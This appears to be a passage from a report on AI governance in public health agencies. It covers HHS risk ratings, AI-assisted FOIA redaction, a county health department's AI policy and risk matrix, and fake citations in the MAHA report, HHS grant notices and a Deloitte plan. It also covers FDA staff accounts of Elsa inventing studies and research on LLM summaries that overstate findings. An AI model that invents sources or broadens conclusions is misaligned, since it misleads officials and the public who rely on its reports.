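- The other two are for reviewing applications to health workforce programmes. One would "do the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays. HHS did not list either as even presumed to be high-impact, and neither was in use yet.

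HHS has a reasonable case on the first tool. Staff had been tracking the information "manually and inconsistently", and a program that flags missing fields could help them follow up sooner. If they still read the original notices, the extracted data may not be a principal basis for any decision. But extraction can shape a decision if a caseworker reads only the extracted fields. A report might mention halfway through a long paragraph that a child is afraid of an adult in the house, and if the tool leaves this out, the caseworker will judge the report without it. HHS's case is weaker for the essay scorer, because if staff read only the essays with high scores, the AI has in practice rejected the rest.

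Critics doubt that HHS is reading the definition in good faith. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the department might be using "an opportunistic reading of the definition to avoid safeguards", and complained that HHS gives its reasons in two sentences. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said of agencies in general that outsiders can't check their exemptions without a full analysis. Wirtschafter was surprised by the low count because the definition names human health and safety. HHS did not answer FedScoop's repeated requests, which included detailed questions. But FedScoop notes that the inventory does not show whether HHS has misclassified anything.

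The low count is still hard to explain. More than half of the uses were in pre-deployment or pilot phases, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*, but HHS rated two tools at that stage high-impact, so an early stage does not rule out the rating. In its AI strategy, HHS plans to use AI to speed up drug approvals, decisions on insurance claims and grant review. AI could help with the paperwork in all three without being a principal basis for any decision, but HHS would have to show this for each tool, and two sentences are not enough to do that.

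### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the seven practices or stop using high-impact tools that did not comply. HHS committed to doing so in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), issued in September 2025. It also expected to develop "clear metrics to evaluate potential high-impact use" and a waiver procedure, and promised to share its evaluations publicly.

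FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported uneven results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and either retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Energy changed two deployed uses, both based on Microsoft's Copilot, from high-impact to not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Waivers were rare, probably in part because changing a rating is easier than justifying a waiver every year.

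HHS, Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation and Commerce neither replied nor posted updated inventories. In June, HHS's inventory page still listed 29 January as the date of its last review. HHS may not have missed the deadline, however, because it may have had nothing to report on its own ratings. OMB requires agencies to report on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, and HHS listed both of its high-impact uses as undeployed. The public can also learn less about a tool that is not rated high-impact, because agencies do not have to report this information for it.

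### Redaction: low-risk or high-impact?

The CDC includes redaction among the low-risk uses it describes at state and local agencies, but the Department of Labor rates a tool that removes personal information from text fields as high-impact. It is the only one of the 28 uses listed individually in the department's *SI Use Case Inventory* with that rating. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).) According to an earlier inventory from the Department of Labor (2025), a commercial scrubber first removes personal identifiers, and a second program then looks for additional names. The FBI rates its redaction tools as low-impact, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

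The two ratings reflect different assumptions about what happens after the tool has run. Labor's rating makes sense if the output largely determines what the agency releases, since privacy is among the six protected things and nobody can take back a name once it is public. The department's description of the tool emphasises savings in manual effort and does not mention a person checking each record. The CDC's label fits a process in which staff review the redacted text before release, as the CDC generally advises. Under the federal test, such a review would not settle whether the use is high-impact. A reviewer who reads every page in full has an independent basis for releasing the text, but one who only approves or rejects the tool's suggestions does not, because the tool makes no suggestion for a name it missed.

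HHS is now testing this kind of work on a large scale. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to federal records, with exemptions for matters such as privacy and trade secrets. The backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and several departments are turning to AI for help. HHS's tool uses large language models to suggest what to redact and under which exemption, and authorised users review, edit and finalise the redactions. HHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2026) estimates that the system holds personal information on a million or more people, which may include Social Security numbers and medical records. The tool's internal logs can contain the exact text it removed, and HHS keeps them for 18 months, so redacting sensitive data this way also creates a new store of it.

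In one test, the tool processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. The department reports that human analysts review and approve all suggestions. At five seconds each, an analyst would need more than 200 hours to approve the redactions from this test, not including any search for missed names.

HHS also reports that "in the pages manually reviewed", the tool had not missed a single name, personal address or identifying number. That is a good result, but HHS does not say how many pages were reviewed. If analysts had checked 500 pages at random and found no misses, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6% (by the usual statistical rule, three divided by the sample size), or nearly 80 of the 13,089 pages. The department's other figure, an error rate below 5%, is even harder to interpret because HHS does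 not specify whether it refers to pages or redactions. Five per cent of the pages would be about 650, while 5% of the redactions would be more than 7,400. HHS also does not say how many of the errors exposed information and how many hid it needlessly.

Dent (2026) points out in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that AI might also lead agencies to withhold more than they should. A tool that blacked out every proper noun would leak very few names but make many records useless. Yildirim (2026) notes in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* that journalists, activists and lawmakers use FOIA requests to hold agencies to account. They can appeal against a redaction without being able to see what is under it, whereas a patient whose name is released may not even know that the record exists.

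Under the federal definition, redacting medical or personal records appears to be high-impact unless someone reads the pages independently. The HHS trial might be exempt as a pilot, although a system with data on a million people is hard to describe as limited in scale. A defined review process would have to cover the text the tool did not mark. Analysts could read a random sample of pages in full without seeing the tool's suggestions, count missed names and needless redactions separately, and read every page of the most sensitive files. For a county that redacts street names from a few restaurant complaints, one careful read by a colleague would probably be enough.

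## A county health department's four risk levels

In February 2026, the Association of Ohio Health Commissioners asked the state's 111 local health districts about their use of AI, and 54 replied. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports that 83% of these districts (about 45) knew of AI use in their offices, but only 28% (about 15) had a written AI policy. At least 30 were therefore using AI without one. The districts that didn't reply may differ, but those 30 alone are more than a quarter of the state's total.

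A third of the districts had no one clearly in charge of AI decisions, and 65% had given no formal training. Yet 93% did not allow AI tools to handle sensitive or protected data. Most of them must therefore have relied on an unwritten rule or a general privacy policy, and employees can easily misjudge how either applies to a chatbot. Smaller districts were less likely to have formal governance.

The Ashland County Health Department is a small employer. It spent $981,911 on salaries in 2024, according to the Ohio Auditor of State's *Ashland County District Board of Health*. That would pay about 20 people $50,000 each. The department investigates infectious diseases, runs vaccination clinics, carries out inspections and issues permits. Ashland Source reported that the county's board of health unanimously approved an AI policy. The policy gives 1 July 2026 as its effective date. Health commissioner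 Vickie Taylor halted most AI use until employees had taken AI training. Taylor told the outlet that the department should not let AI "go rampant" and then find, when something happened, that it had no policy or documentation.

The policy is part of a 129-page manual with a risk matrix, a register of approved uses and a set of forms. Review and approval become stricter as the risk rises. Unlike the CDC's guides, the manual has named risk levels, with examples and an approver for each.

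### The levels

| Level | Examples | Main safeguards | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Agendas, meeting summaries, routine letters, grammar, brainstorming | Approved tool; no personal or confidential data; human review before use | Supervisor |
| Moderate | Grant applications, strategic plans, survey summaries, policy research, training materials | Supervisor's review; check of facts and citations; review for bias and completeness | Supervisor and AI governance committee |
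| High | Identifiable health or personal data, personnel matters, enforcement, clinical support, contract review | Formal risk assessment; qualified reviewer; privacy, security and legal review; audit trail | Leadership team |
| Critical | Data breaches, violations of law, harmful misinformation, AI recommendations that shape decisions without human oversight | Immediate notice to leadership; investigation; suspension of the tool if necessary | Health commissioner, with committee review |

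The department approves each type of use once and reconsiders it every year, but someone has to review every text the AI helps produce. Its register lists eight uses approved from 1 July 2026. Summarising meetings is low-risk, and the other seven, including grant writing and health education materials, are moderate-risk. The register has no high-risk uses yet, so nobody knows how well the stricter half of the scale works in practice.

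The department has approved Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and a content platform called Magai. Staff may give ChatGPT and Magai only public or de-identified data. Staff may also give Copilot internal documents and approved confidential data, but they may give it identifiable health information only if the department has specifically approved and configured Copilot for that purpose.

### Material use and prohibited decisions

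Besides the level of risk, the department considers how much the AI contributed. "Material AI use" means that a tool "meaningfully influences, creates, changes, recommends, or helps determine" the content or outcome of a piece of work. This is a lower bar than the federal principal-basis test, since an output can influence a decision without being a main reason for it. Help with spelling, grammar, formatting, transcription or scheduling generally doesn't count unless it materially changes the meaning.

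That condition is hard to apply to transcription. If a nurse dictates "no fever" and the software writes "fever", the meaning has changed, but nobody will know until someone compares the transcript with the recording. The department would do better to treat transcripts of patient interviews as material from the start.

A use can be material without being risky. If AI writes a whole slide presentation about office recycling, the employee has to document the use even though an error would hardly matter.

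The department also prohibits certain uses. AI may not determine quarantine, isolation, eligibility for services, permits, inspection outcomes, violations or penalties, and staff may not use it to diagnose patients or recommend treatment. It cannot be the sole basis for hiring or disciplining someone, or the sole source for interpreting a law. An employee could use AI to improve the wording of a letter about a permit, but not to decide whether to grant the permit.

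A banned use can go ahead with express authorisation from the department's governance body, its lawyers and its privacy or security leaders, as long as qualified people keep the final authority. This exception is reasonable for a trial of software that sorts job applications, for example. But the list of banned uses also includes fabricated citations and unsupported statistics in official records, which nobody should be able to authorise. The department needs separate lists for uses that require special permission and things that staff may never do.

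### Checking and recording

Qualified staff must review AI-assisted work before the department relies on it or releases it. Reviewers must know the subject well enough to judge the text and have the authority to reject it. Clinical, legal, enforcement and emergency texts require a closer review and, where appropriate, a second reviewer. The reviewers' checklist covers facts, citations, statistics, equity, accessibility, hallucinations and final approval. It has no box for omissions, although the department makes reviewers responsible for completeness.

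For material uses, the employee also fills in a log, which the reviewer signs. It covers the tool, the purpose, the prompts in brief, the kinds of data entered, ten checks, any significant corrections and the location of the final document. This gives the department most of a defined review process, but the form has no space for the sources staff used, which the policy requires them to document. A colleague who sees a tick beside "Statistical Review" cannot tell which table the reviewer opened.

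The space for corrections may be the most useful part of the log. If a reviewer reports no corrections in 30 logs in a row, a supervisor can reread a few texts to check whether the drafts were good or the reviewer was skimming.

Documentation also matters because every US state has a public records law, and a conversation with a chatbot may fall under it. The Network for Public Health Law's *Generative AI and Health Departments* cites Washington state guidance that an AI interaction about public business is a public record, even if the employee used a personal account. How long an agency must keep the record depends on the record's content and function. San José warns city employees that their prompts may become public, and Wisconsin counts generative AI output among its records.

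Ashland's staff must assume that their AI conversations about the department's business may be open to public records review, unless its lawyers decide otherwise. They must store official documents in the department's own systems, not only in the AI tool, and keep prompts and outputs for as long as the records rules require. The log's brief description of the prompts does not replace the prompts themselves, so an employee who drafts a policy in ChatGPT should save the conversation too.

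### Reporting incidents

An employee who discovers a problem stops using the tool or text if appropriate, tells a supervisor and completes an incident form. This should happen within one business day if feasible. Reportable incidents include personal data in an unapproved tool, fabricated information in the department's work and a missing log. If an incident involves personal data, security, public communications or legal exposure, the employee must also tell the director of operations or the commissioner.

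The department then limits the damage, for example by correcting the text or suspending the tool, and rates the severity on a scale from low to critical. An investigator looks for the cause, which may be poor training or a fault at the vendor, and the governance committee reviews every critical incident. If a reviewer removes an invented statistic before anyone uses the text, a log entry seems to be enough. The committee should read these entries too, because repeated near misses can reveal a problem before it causes harm.

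### How the risk matrix scores a use

Appendix C of the manual contains a matrix for determining a proposed use's risk level. The assessor scores the use from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk) in each of ten categories: privacy, security, law and regulation, operations, accuracy, equity and bias, public trust, finance, records management, and dependency on AI. An average of up to 2.0 means low risk, 2.1 to 3.0 moderate, 3.1 to 4.0 high, and anything above that critical.

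The trouble with an average is that harmless categories can cancel out a dangerous one. A use that scores 5 for privacy and 1 for everything else has a total of 14 and an average of 1.4. That makes it low-risk, so a supervisor can approve it. More generally, if *k* categories score 5 and the others score 1, the average is

(5*k* + 10 − *k*) / 10 = 1 + 0.4*k*.

A use with two 5s is therefore still low-risk, at 1.8. Five 5s give exactly 3.0, which is moderate, and a use needs six 5s to be high-risk.

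The department requires assessors to write down mitigation measures whenever a category scores 4 or 5. This draws attention to the problem but leaves the decision with the same approver. The scale also combines likelihood and consequence in one number without defining a 3 or a 4, so two careful assessors could give quite different scores.

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) also averages scores, but some failures override the average. PAHO's *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026), developed with the Inter-American Development Bank, has five "hard fail" rules for riskier uses. For example, if staff have no working way to override a system, the project goes back for redesign whatever its other scores. PAHO also considers whether a use involves identifiable health data when it assigns the use to one of three tiers, and it tells agencies to choose the higher tier if they are unsure. Ashland could fix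 most of the problem by adding a rule that a 5 in any category makes a use at least high-risk.

### Three tasks

The scores below are illustrative, and another assessor might well score several rows a point higher or lower. The last row gives the level that follows from the department's written examples.

| Category | Grant application with local statistics | Measles exposure notice | Summary of case notes with names |
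|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Security | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Law and regulation | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Operations | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Equity and bias | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Public trust | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Finance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Records management | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dependency on AI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2.1** | **2.9** | **2.0** |
| Level by average | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
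| Level by examples | Moderate | High | High |

The employee needs no new approval for the grant application because the register already lists grant writing with ChatGPT as a moderate-risk use. A wrong figure could mislead the funder or lose the department the grant, but anyone who looks up the figure will find the mistake. The reviewer can check local figures, including their years and age groups, against a source such as University Hospitals' *Ashland County Community Health Needs Assessment* (2025), which the hospital system and the department use in their planning. A supervisor then reviews the draft, and the employee completes a log.

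Local statistics are occasionally sensitive. If the application states that three teenagers in one township have a particular infection, neighbours may work out who they are. The department requires staff to suppress or change such small numbers when necessary.

A measles exposure notice tells people who were in a certain place at a certain time that they may have been infected, and what to do next. The department can write it entirely from information it is about to publish, yet a mistake could do serious harm. If the draft gives the wrong day, the exposed families won't know they need advice. Vaccination can still prevent measles for about three days after exposure, so a correction the following week would come too late for that.

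The matrix puts the notice at moderate risk, but the department's examples of high-risk uses include public health communications "with community impact". The examples are the better guide, and they also settle the case of the nurse manager's measles letter, which the CDC's guides leave open. A high-risk text needs a second reviewer. One nurse could check the place, date and times against the case file, and another could check the instructions against current guidance, before an authorised official releases the notice. A health official still decides who must stay at home, and AI may only help to word that decision.

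The governance committee normally meets once a quarter, so the department would have to approve this use before an outbreak. It could prepare a template at the same time, in which only the place and times change, leaving very little for the AI to write.

Suppose a supervisor wants a one-page summary of the week's case notes, including patients' names, for a meeting of the nurses who wrote the notes. If the summary lists a closed case as open, a nurse will correct it immediately. Judged only by the harm an error could do, the summary is about as risky as any other meeting summary, and the matrix rates it low.

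The department's examples nevertheless make it high-risk because the notes contain identifiable health information. Entering that information into the tool creates a risk even if the summary is perfect. An employee who pasted the notes into ChatGPT would send patients' diagnoses to an outside company, possibly in violation of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The Network for Public Health Law explains that a company may need to sign a business associate agreement, a contract on protecting health data, before it processes such data for a health department that HIPAA covers. Ashland requires this agreement where the law does. The tool must also have specific approval for health information, and the commissioner or another designated authority must authorise the use.

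Sensitive data is therefore a separate reason for stricter review. Before anyone writes a prompt, that review has to establish whether the tool is approved for the data and whether the task needs the names. Deleting the names may not be enough, because in a small county a person's age and job can identify them. The department has staff consult the director of nursing about complex cases.

Once the data is safe, the nurses' own read-through is enough for the summary. The measles notice needs much more checking, even though its prompt contains almost nothing sensitive. Ashland rates both risks on one scale, so it risks requiring elaborate review of a text that hardly needs it. Separate ratings for the data and for the consequences of an error would avoid this.

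### Difficulties for the staff

The manual gives conflicting rules for approval. The risk management section, which the first table above follows, requires approval from a supervisor and the governance committee for moderate-risk uses, and from the leadership team for high-risk uses. But in the workflow section and Appendix C, the committee alone approves moderate-risk uses, and the committee and leadership team both approve high-risk ones.

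The conflict matters most for high-risk uses because the committee has a permanent IT and security representative. If the leadership team can decide alone, it could approve a tool for patient records without that person's vote, although the tool would still need a security review. The department should keep the version in Appendix C and delete the other one.

The critical level is confusing for a different reason, which is that it covers both incidents and proposals. In the section on risk management, most of the examples are things that have already gone wrong, such as data breaches and system outages, and the safeguards are emergency measures (notify, investigate, suspend). Yet the approval table names the commissioner as the approver, which makes sense only for proposals. In Appendix C, the critical examples are mostly proposals, including AI diagnoses and automated enforcement, which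 the department generally prohibits. An employee who wanted to propose a tool that suggests treatments would find instructions for reporting an incident under "critical". The department already has a severity scale for incidents, so it could reserve the word "critical" for incidents and put unacceptable proposals on the list of prohibited uses.

The logs and reviews also take time. Employees must complete the log for many kinds of routine work, including reports, presentations, grant applications and public messages. If 20 employees each made material use of AI twice a week and spent ten minutes on each log, logging would take nearly seven hours a week, or about 350 hours a year, not counting any fact-checking. The committee also has to complete a ten-part worksheet every quarter and a 14-part review every year. Hiring someone to do this work would be difficult, since the department spent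 about $414,000 more than it received in 2024.

A small staff also makes independent review harder. The director of operations is listed as the owner of all three approved tools and chair of the committee that reviews them, and also receives incident reports. For its highest tier, PAHO excludes the project's leader and main developers from the review team. Ashland may not have enough people for that, but it could trade reviews with a neighbouring district a few times a year.

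### The Kansas guide and the case for simpler rules

The Kansas guide that the CDC recommends, *Developing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies for Public Health Organizations* (Lin, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), takes a lighter approach. It offers sample provisions for agencies to adapt, with sections on privacy, bias, human oversight, transparency, community engagement and training. It draws on city and state policies, a literature review and comments from 14 reviewers.

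A slide presentation about the Kansas Health Institute's guide, *Developing AI Policies for Public Health Organizations* (2025), includes a sample rule with only two risk levels. The user oversees low-risk tasks, while higher-risk tasks go through the organisation's established quality assurance process. Another provision prohibits fully automated decisions, especially about who qualifies for services. The institute also suggests protecting employees who report misuse of AI, which would fit well with Ashland's incident procedure.

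An agency with two levels needs no new committee, and staff already know the procedure for a press release or a grant application. But the sample rule does not define higher risk, and existing quality assurance may not suit AI. For example, a manager who has spent years reviewing colleagues' drafts may never have had to check whether a cited article exists.

The Georgia Department of Community Health's four-page policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, has an even simpler rule, which requires a person to review AI output before anyone acts on it for an operational, legal, clinical, financial or programmatic purpose. The rule is easy to remember, but like the CDC's principles, it applies to everything in the same way. In Australia, the Victorian Department of Health's *Standards for the use of AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) instead uses a quick triage. Some proposals need only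 a few targeted requirements from existing approval processes, while others get a fuller evaluation. PAHO estimates that its assessment takes 5 to 7 minutes for everyday uses such as drafting and 25 to 35 minutes for the highest tier.

*The State of AI in Public Health*, a 2025 survey by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, found that 64% of respondents named a lack of established guidance as a barrier. The CDC recommends "concise, practical" guidance, which is probably right for small departments. If a log takes longer than the task, people will be tempted to skip it or to call their use of AI minor, and the department will learn less than it would have from a two-line note.

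Ashland's detail has advantages too. Examples settle arguments before they start, and a signed log helps when a journalist requests the records or a funder questions a figure. Taylor wanted documentation for good reason. But most employees don't need all 129 pages. They could work from a single page with two questions:

1. Does the prompt contain information about an identifiable person, or anything else confidential? If so, remove it or use a tool approved for that data.
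2. Could someone act on an error and come to harm before anyone noticed it? If so, a named person compares the text with its source, records which source they used and signs.

For everything else, the author's own careful reading would do. The committee could keep the full manual for new tools and difficult cases.

Ohio's health commissioners are developing a policy template that accounts for the state's records and data protection laws, according to Schott and Warner. A shared template would spare small departments from each writing a manual like Ashland's. The commissioners also plan a pilot that would give every district access to paid AI tools, since most of the districts that have adopted AI use free ones.

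## Evidence summaries with invented sources and overstated findings

A reviewer can compare a text with its source only if the source exists. On 22 May 2025, the US government published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, which cited several sources that apparently did not exist. The report came from a commission of cabinet officials and government scientists led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. President Trump had asked for an account of the root causes of chronic illness. The commission called its work an "evidence-based foundation" for new policies and planned to publish a strategy that August.

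### The missing studies

Seven of the sources cited in the MAHA report did not appear to exist, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, published a week later. The reporters searched for the titles, checked the journals' tables of contents and contacted the people named as authors.

One reference attributed a paper on adolescent anxiety in *JAMA Pediatrics* to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who studies the subject but told NOTUS that the paper was not real. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, found an error page at the link and a different article by other authors in the cited issue. A university spokesperson confirmed that the psychiatric researcher Robert Findling had not written the cited article on drug advertising, and the lung specialist Harold Farber denied writing one on asthma drugs. References like these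 are convincing because they combine a real expert, a real journal and a title the expert might well have used.

The exact count is uncertain. Tuquero counts four nonexistent titles and classifies three other citations as misdescribed. Part of the difference may be because a badly garbled reference to a real paper can be hard to tell from an invented one.

Other sources existed but did not support the commission's claims:

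- The commission cited a review as showing that therapy works as well as psychiatric medicine or better. Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, told NOTUS that it compared antidepressants only with each other and with placebo.
- It cited a study of college students for a claim about screens and children's sleep, and named the wrong journal.
- It reported an 800% rise in antipsychotic prescriptions for children between 1993 and 2009. The researchers had found an eightfold increase between 1995 and 2005.

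A reviewer who only clicked on the links would have missed all three.

### What points to AI

The Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, and Tuquero both report that some web addresses in the footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT users have seen in its output. This is the best evidence of AI use, because it is hard to see how the marker got there unless someone copied those references from an OpenAI product.

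The markers do not prove that AI invented the missing papers. One was on a link to a New York Times product review of baby formula, so a marker shows where a reference came from, not whether it is false. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, called the nonexistent articles a hallmark of AI-generated citations. The pattern supports a strong inference that AI invented the papers, because people who misremember a paper may get the year or journal wrong, but they rarely supply co-authors, page numbers and an identifier for a paper that does not exist.

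The Post's other findings are weaker evidence of AI use. At least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once, and at least 21 links were dead, but careless people also repeat footnotes, and links break when web pages move. No one outside the government knows whether AI wrote the text or misread the real studies, and people exaggerated research findings before chatbots existed.

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt could not say whether HHS had used AI, and HHS did not comment, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Has Been Updated to Replace Citations That Didn’t Exist*. When a congressman asked at a House hearing how the errors had happened under Kennedy's leadership, Kennedy did not answer, Manto reported for NOTUS.

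### What the government changed

Leavitt blamed "formatting issues", and HHS said that it had corrected minor errors and that the substance of the report remained the same. "Formatting" is the wrong word, because readers can still trace a badly formatted reference to a paper, even if it takes longer.

Within hours of the first story, the White House posted a version with all seven missing sources replaced. NOTUS compared archived copies and found that by the next day the White House had changed or replaced at least 18 citations and had stopped marking its corrections. Anyone who had already used the report would not have known which passages to reread.

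The claim about the substance holds for some passages. The commission had cited the nonexistent Keyes paper for the statement that about 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms. The replacement source, from the health policy organisation KFF, gives 21% and 17%, so the original statement was roughly correct.

Elsewhere the text had to change. The commission originally linked advertising to parents' inappropriate requests for antidepressants. In the new version, advertising "is believed to encourage greater use" of several kinds of psychiatric drugs, and the source is a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001.

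Some of the corrections were also wrong. The government replaced the review that had not tested therapy with an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers. Cuijpers told NOTUS that the research covered adults, so it could not support a claim about children, and that the report left out the finding that therapy and antidepressants work better together than either does alone. The government also corrected a garbled reference for the claim that school recess has declined since the 1970s. The real study compares the classroom behaviour of 8- and 9-year-olds with and without daily recess, and does not support the claim. It looks as if someone kept the claims and searched for sources to support them.

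### False citations in a grant programme

HHS had the same problem a year later in its notices for federal grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. In June 2026 it changed the rules for these grants and required programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. HealthDay (2026) reported that, of the seven articles the notices cited in support, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named.

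Kate Talmor, a lawyer for plaintiffs that included two county governments, had checked each reference. Talmor also traced the real articles that HHS might have meant, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). HHS had cited one of them on adolescents' sexual decisions, but it was about infection rates among adults with several partners.

*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) granted part of the plaintiffs' request and blocked the policy while the case continues. In the accompanying opinion, Judge Cooper called the references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This is again an inference, and HHS did not comment. Beyond the false citations, Cooper found more generally that the government had not offered enough evidence. The notices needed evidence because the law reserves three quarters of the programme's money for approaches that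 rigorous evaluation has already proved effective.

### A consultant's health workforce plan

In Canada, the institution admitted using AI. The government of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a 526-page plan to address its shortage of nurses, doctors and other health workers. The first phase includes ten-year staffing projections for 21 occupations and more than 100 recommendations, according to the government's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025).

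Six months after the plan came out, the local news outlet The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan contained at least four citations of papers that did not exist or appeared not to. Deloitte had cited one to support the claim that paying staff incentives to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, a nursing professor listed as a co-author, said the team had never studied cost-effectiveness and had never had the financial data it would have needed. Gail Tomblin Murphy said much the same about a paper on the savings from hiring locally.

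The third was cited for the uncontroversial claim that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic. Its link opened a real article on another subject, and the society that owns the journal later confirmed that it had never published the cited article.

The health department asked Deloitte to check its references, and Deloitte acknowledged that the four were incorrect, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. Deloitte then said it had not used AI to write the plan but had "selectively used" it "to support a small number of research citations". It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

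This defence explains how the errors could have happened. In The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*, Chris Bruce, a resident who complained to the accounting regulator, calls looking for a source to support a finished sentence "a very backwards way to do research". It is also a risky way to use a language model. Etzioni told Tuquero that models often make up a reference when they find no exact match, especially if the user wants support for a specific point.

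The department still stands by the plan. According to *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026), it said the long-term value lay in the forecasting model, which the false citations did not affect. That is plausible for the forecasts, since a staffing projection does not depend on a paper about stress. But the province also has to choose between spending on retention bonuses and on recruitment, and it needs evidence of what each costs. The regulator dropped its investigation because the contract was with Deloitte's consulting company, which it does not oversee. The province has since changed its rules on disclosing AI use in government contracts.

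### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, a generative AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025. The use of AI is undisputed here, but the evidence of errors comes from employees' accounts, not a published document. CNN interviewed six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo, three described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies (the two groups may overlap). Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one employee as saying that anything "you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". Staff gave similarly mixed reports to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*.

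A handful of interviews cannot show how often Elsa produced false references, and the FDA has since released Elsa 4.0. But the agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem and said Elsa was no different from many other large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. The commissioner, Marty Makary, pointed out that staff did not have to use AI, NBC Palm Springs (2025) reported. Elsa also could not open many of the documents that staff need to judge a drug's safety.

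NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reports that Makary told CNN most staff used Elsa for its "organization abilities", including finding studies and summarising meetings. Meeting summaries need little checking, but someone has to look up each study Elsa finds to know that it exists. The employees who complained had evidently done so. Making Elsa optional offers little protection, because the reviewers most tempted to use a fast tool have the least time to check its output.

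### Real studies, broader claims

Checking that every source exists would not catch the kind of error that Cuijpers found. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, measures how often models make it. The models had the original text, so the study tested how faithfully they summarised it rather than what they remembered.

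The material was 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- a result about particular people or a stated share of them becomes a general statement ("parental warmth is protective")
- a result in the past tense moves into the present, as if it held everywhere now
- a description becomes a recommendation

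Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broader forms, as did 46 of the summaries the chatbot DeepSeek wrote after a plain request. In the study, DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralisation for that request is the difference, 26 percentage points.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. DeepSeek's count rose to 87, and ChatGPT-4o's rose from 65 to 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, from 31 to 24. Across the models, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of something end up thinking of it, but they did not test this. An agency can't assume that asking for accuracy in a prompt helps.

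In one trial, either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that the original conclusion did not make.

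People overstate research too, so for the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The ratio is smaller when expressed in percentages. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, the models' share would be about 76%, or nearly twice as high. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have overstated the findings more often.

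A more basic limit is that Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original texts and did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Changing "coffee did not result in more irregular heartbeats" to "coffee does not increase" them counts as an overgeneralisation, though few readers would come to harm. The share of dangerous errors is therefore lower than the reported overgeneralisation rates. Dropping the age group or dose from a finding matters far more to a health agency than changing the tense.

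Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of their models in March 2025. Today's models are much stronger but may still overstate findings, since most of the newer models in that test did worse than the older ones. In Zyskind's 2026 tests, leading models also tended to overstate what related papers had established. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but many chatbots don't let users change this setting.

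Changing the task may help more. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* reports that larger models rarely invented anything when they extracted predefined items from a single paper. Staff could ask for a table of each study's population, place, dates, comparison and result, and check it before writing the summary. An agency could try both methods on 20 papers its staff know well and count the missing qualifications.

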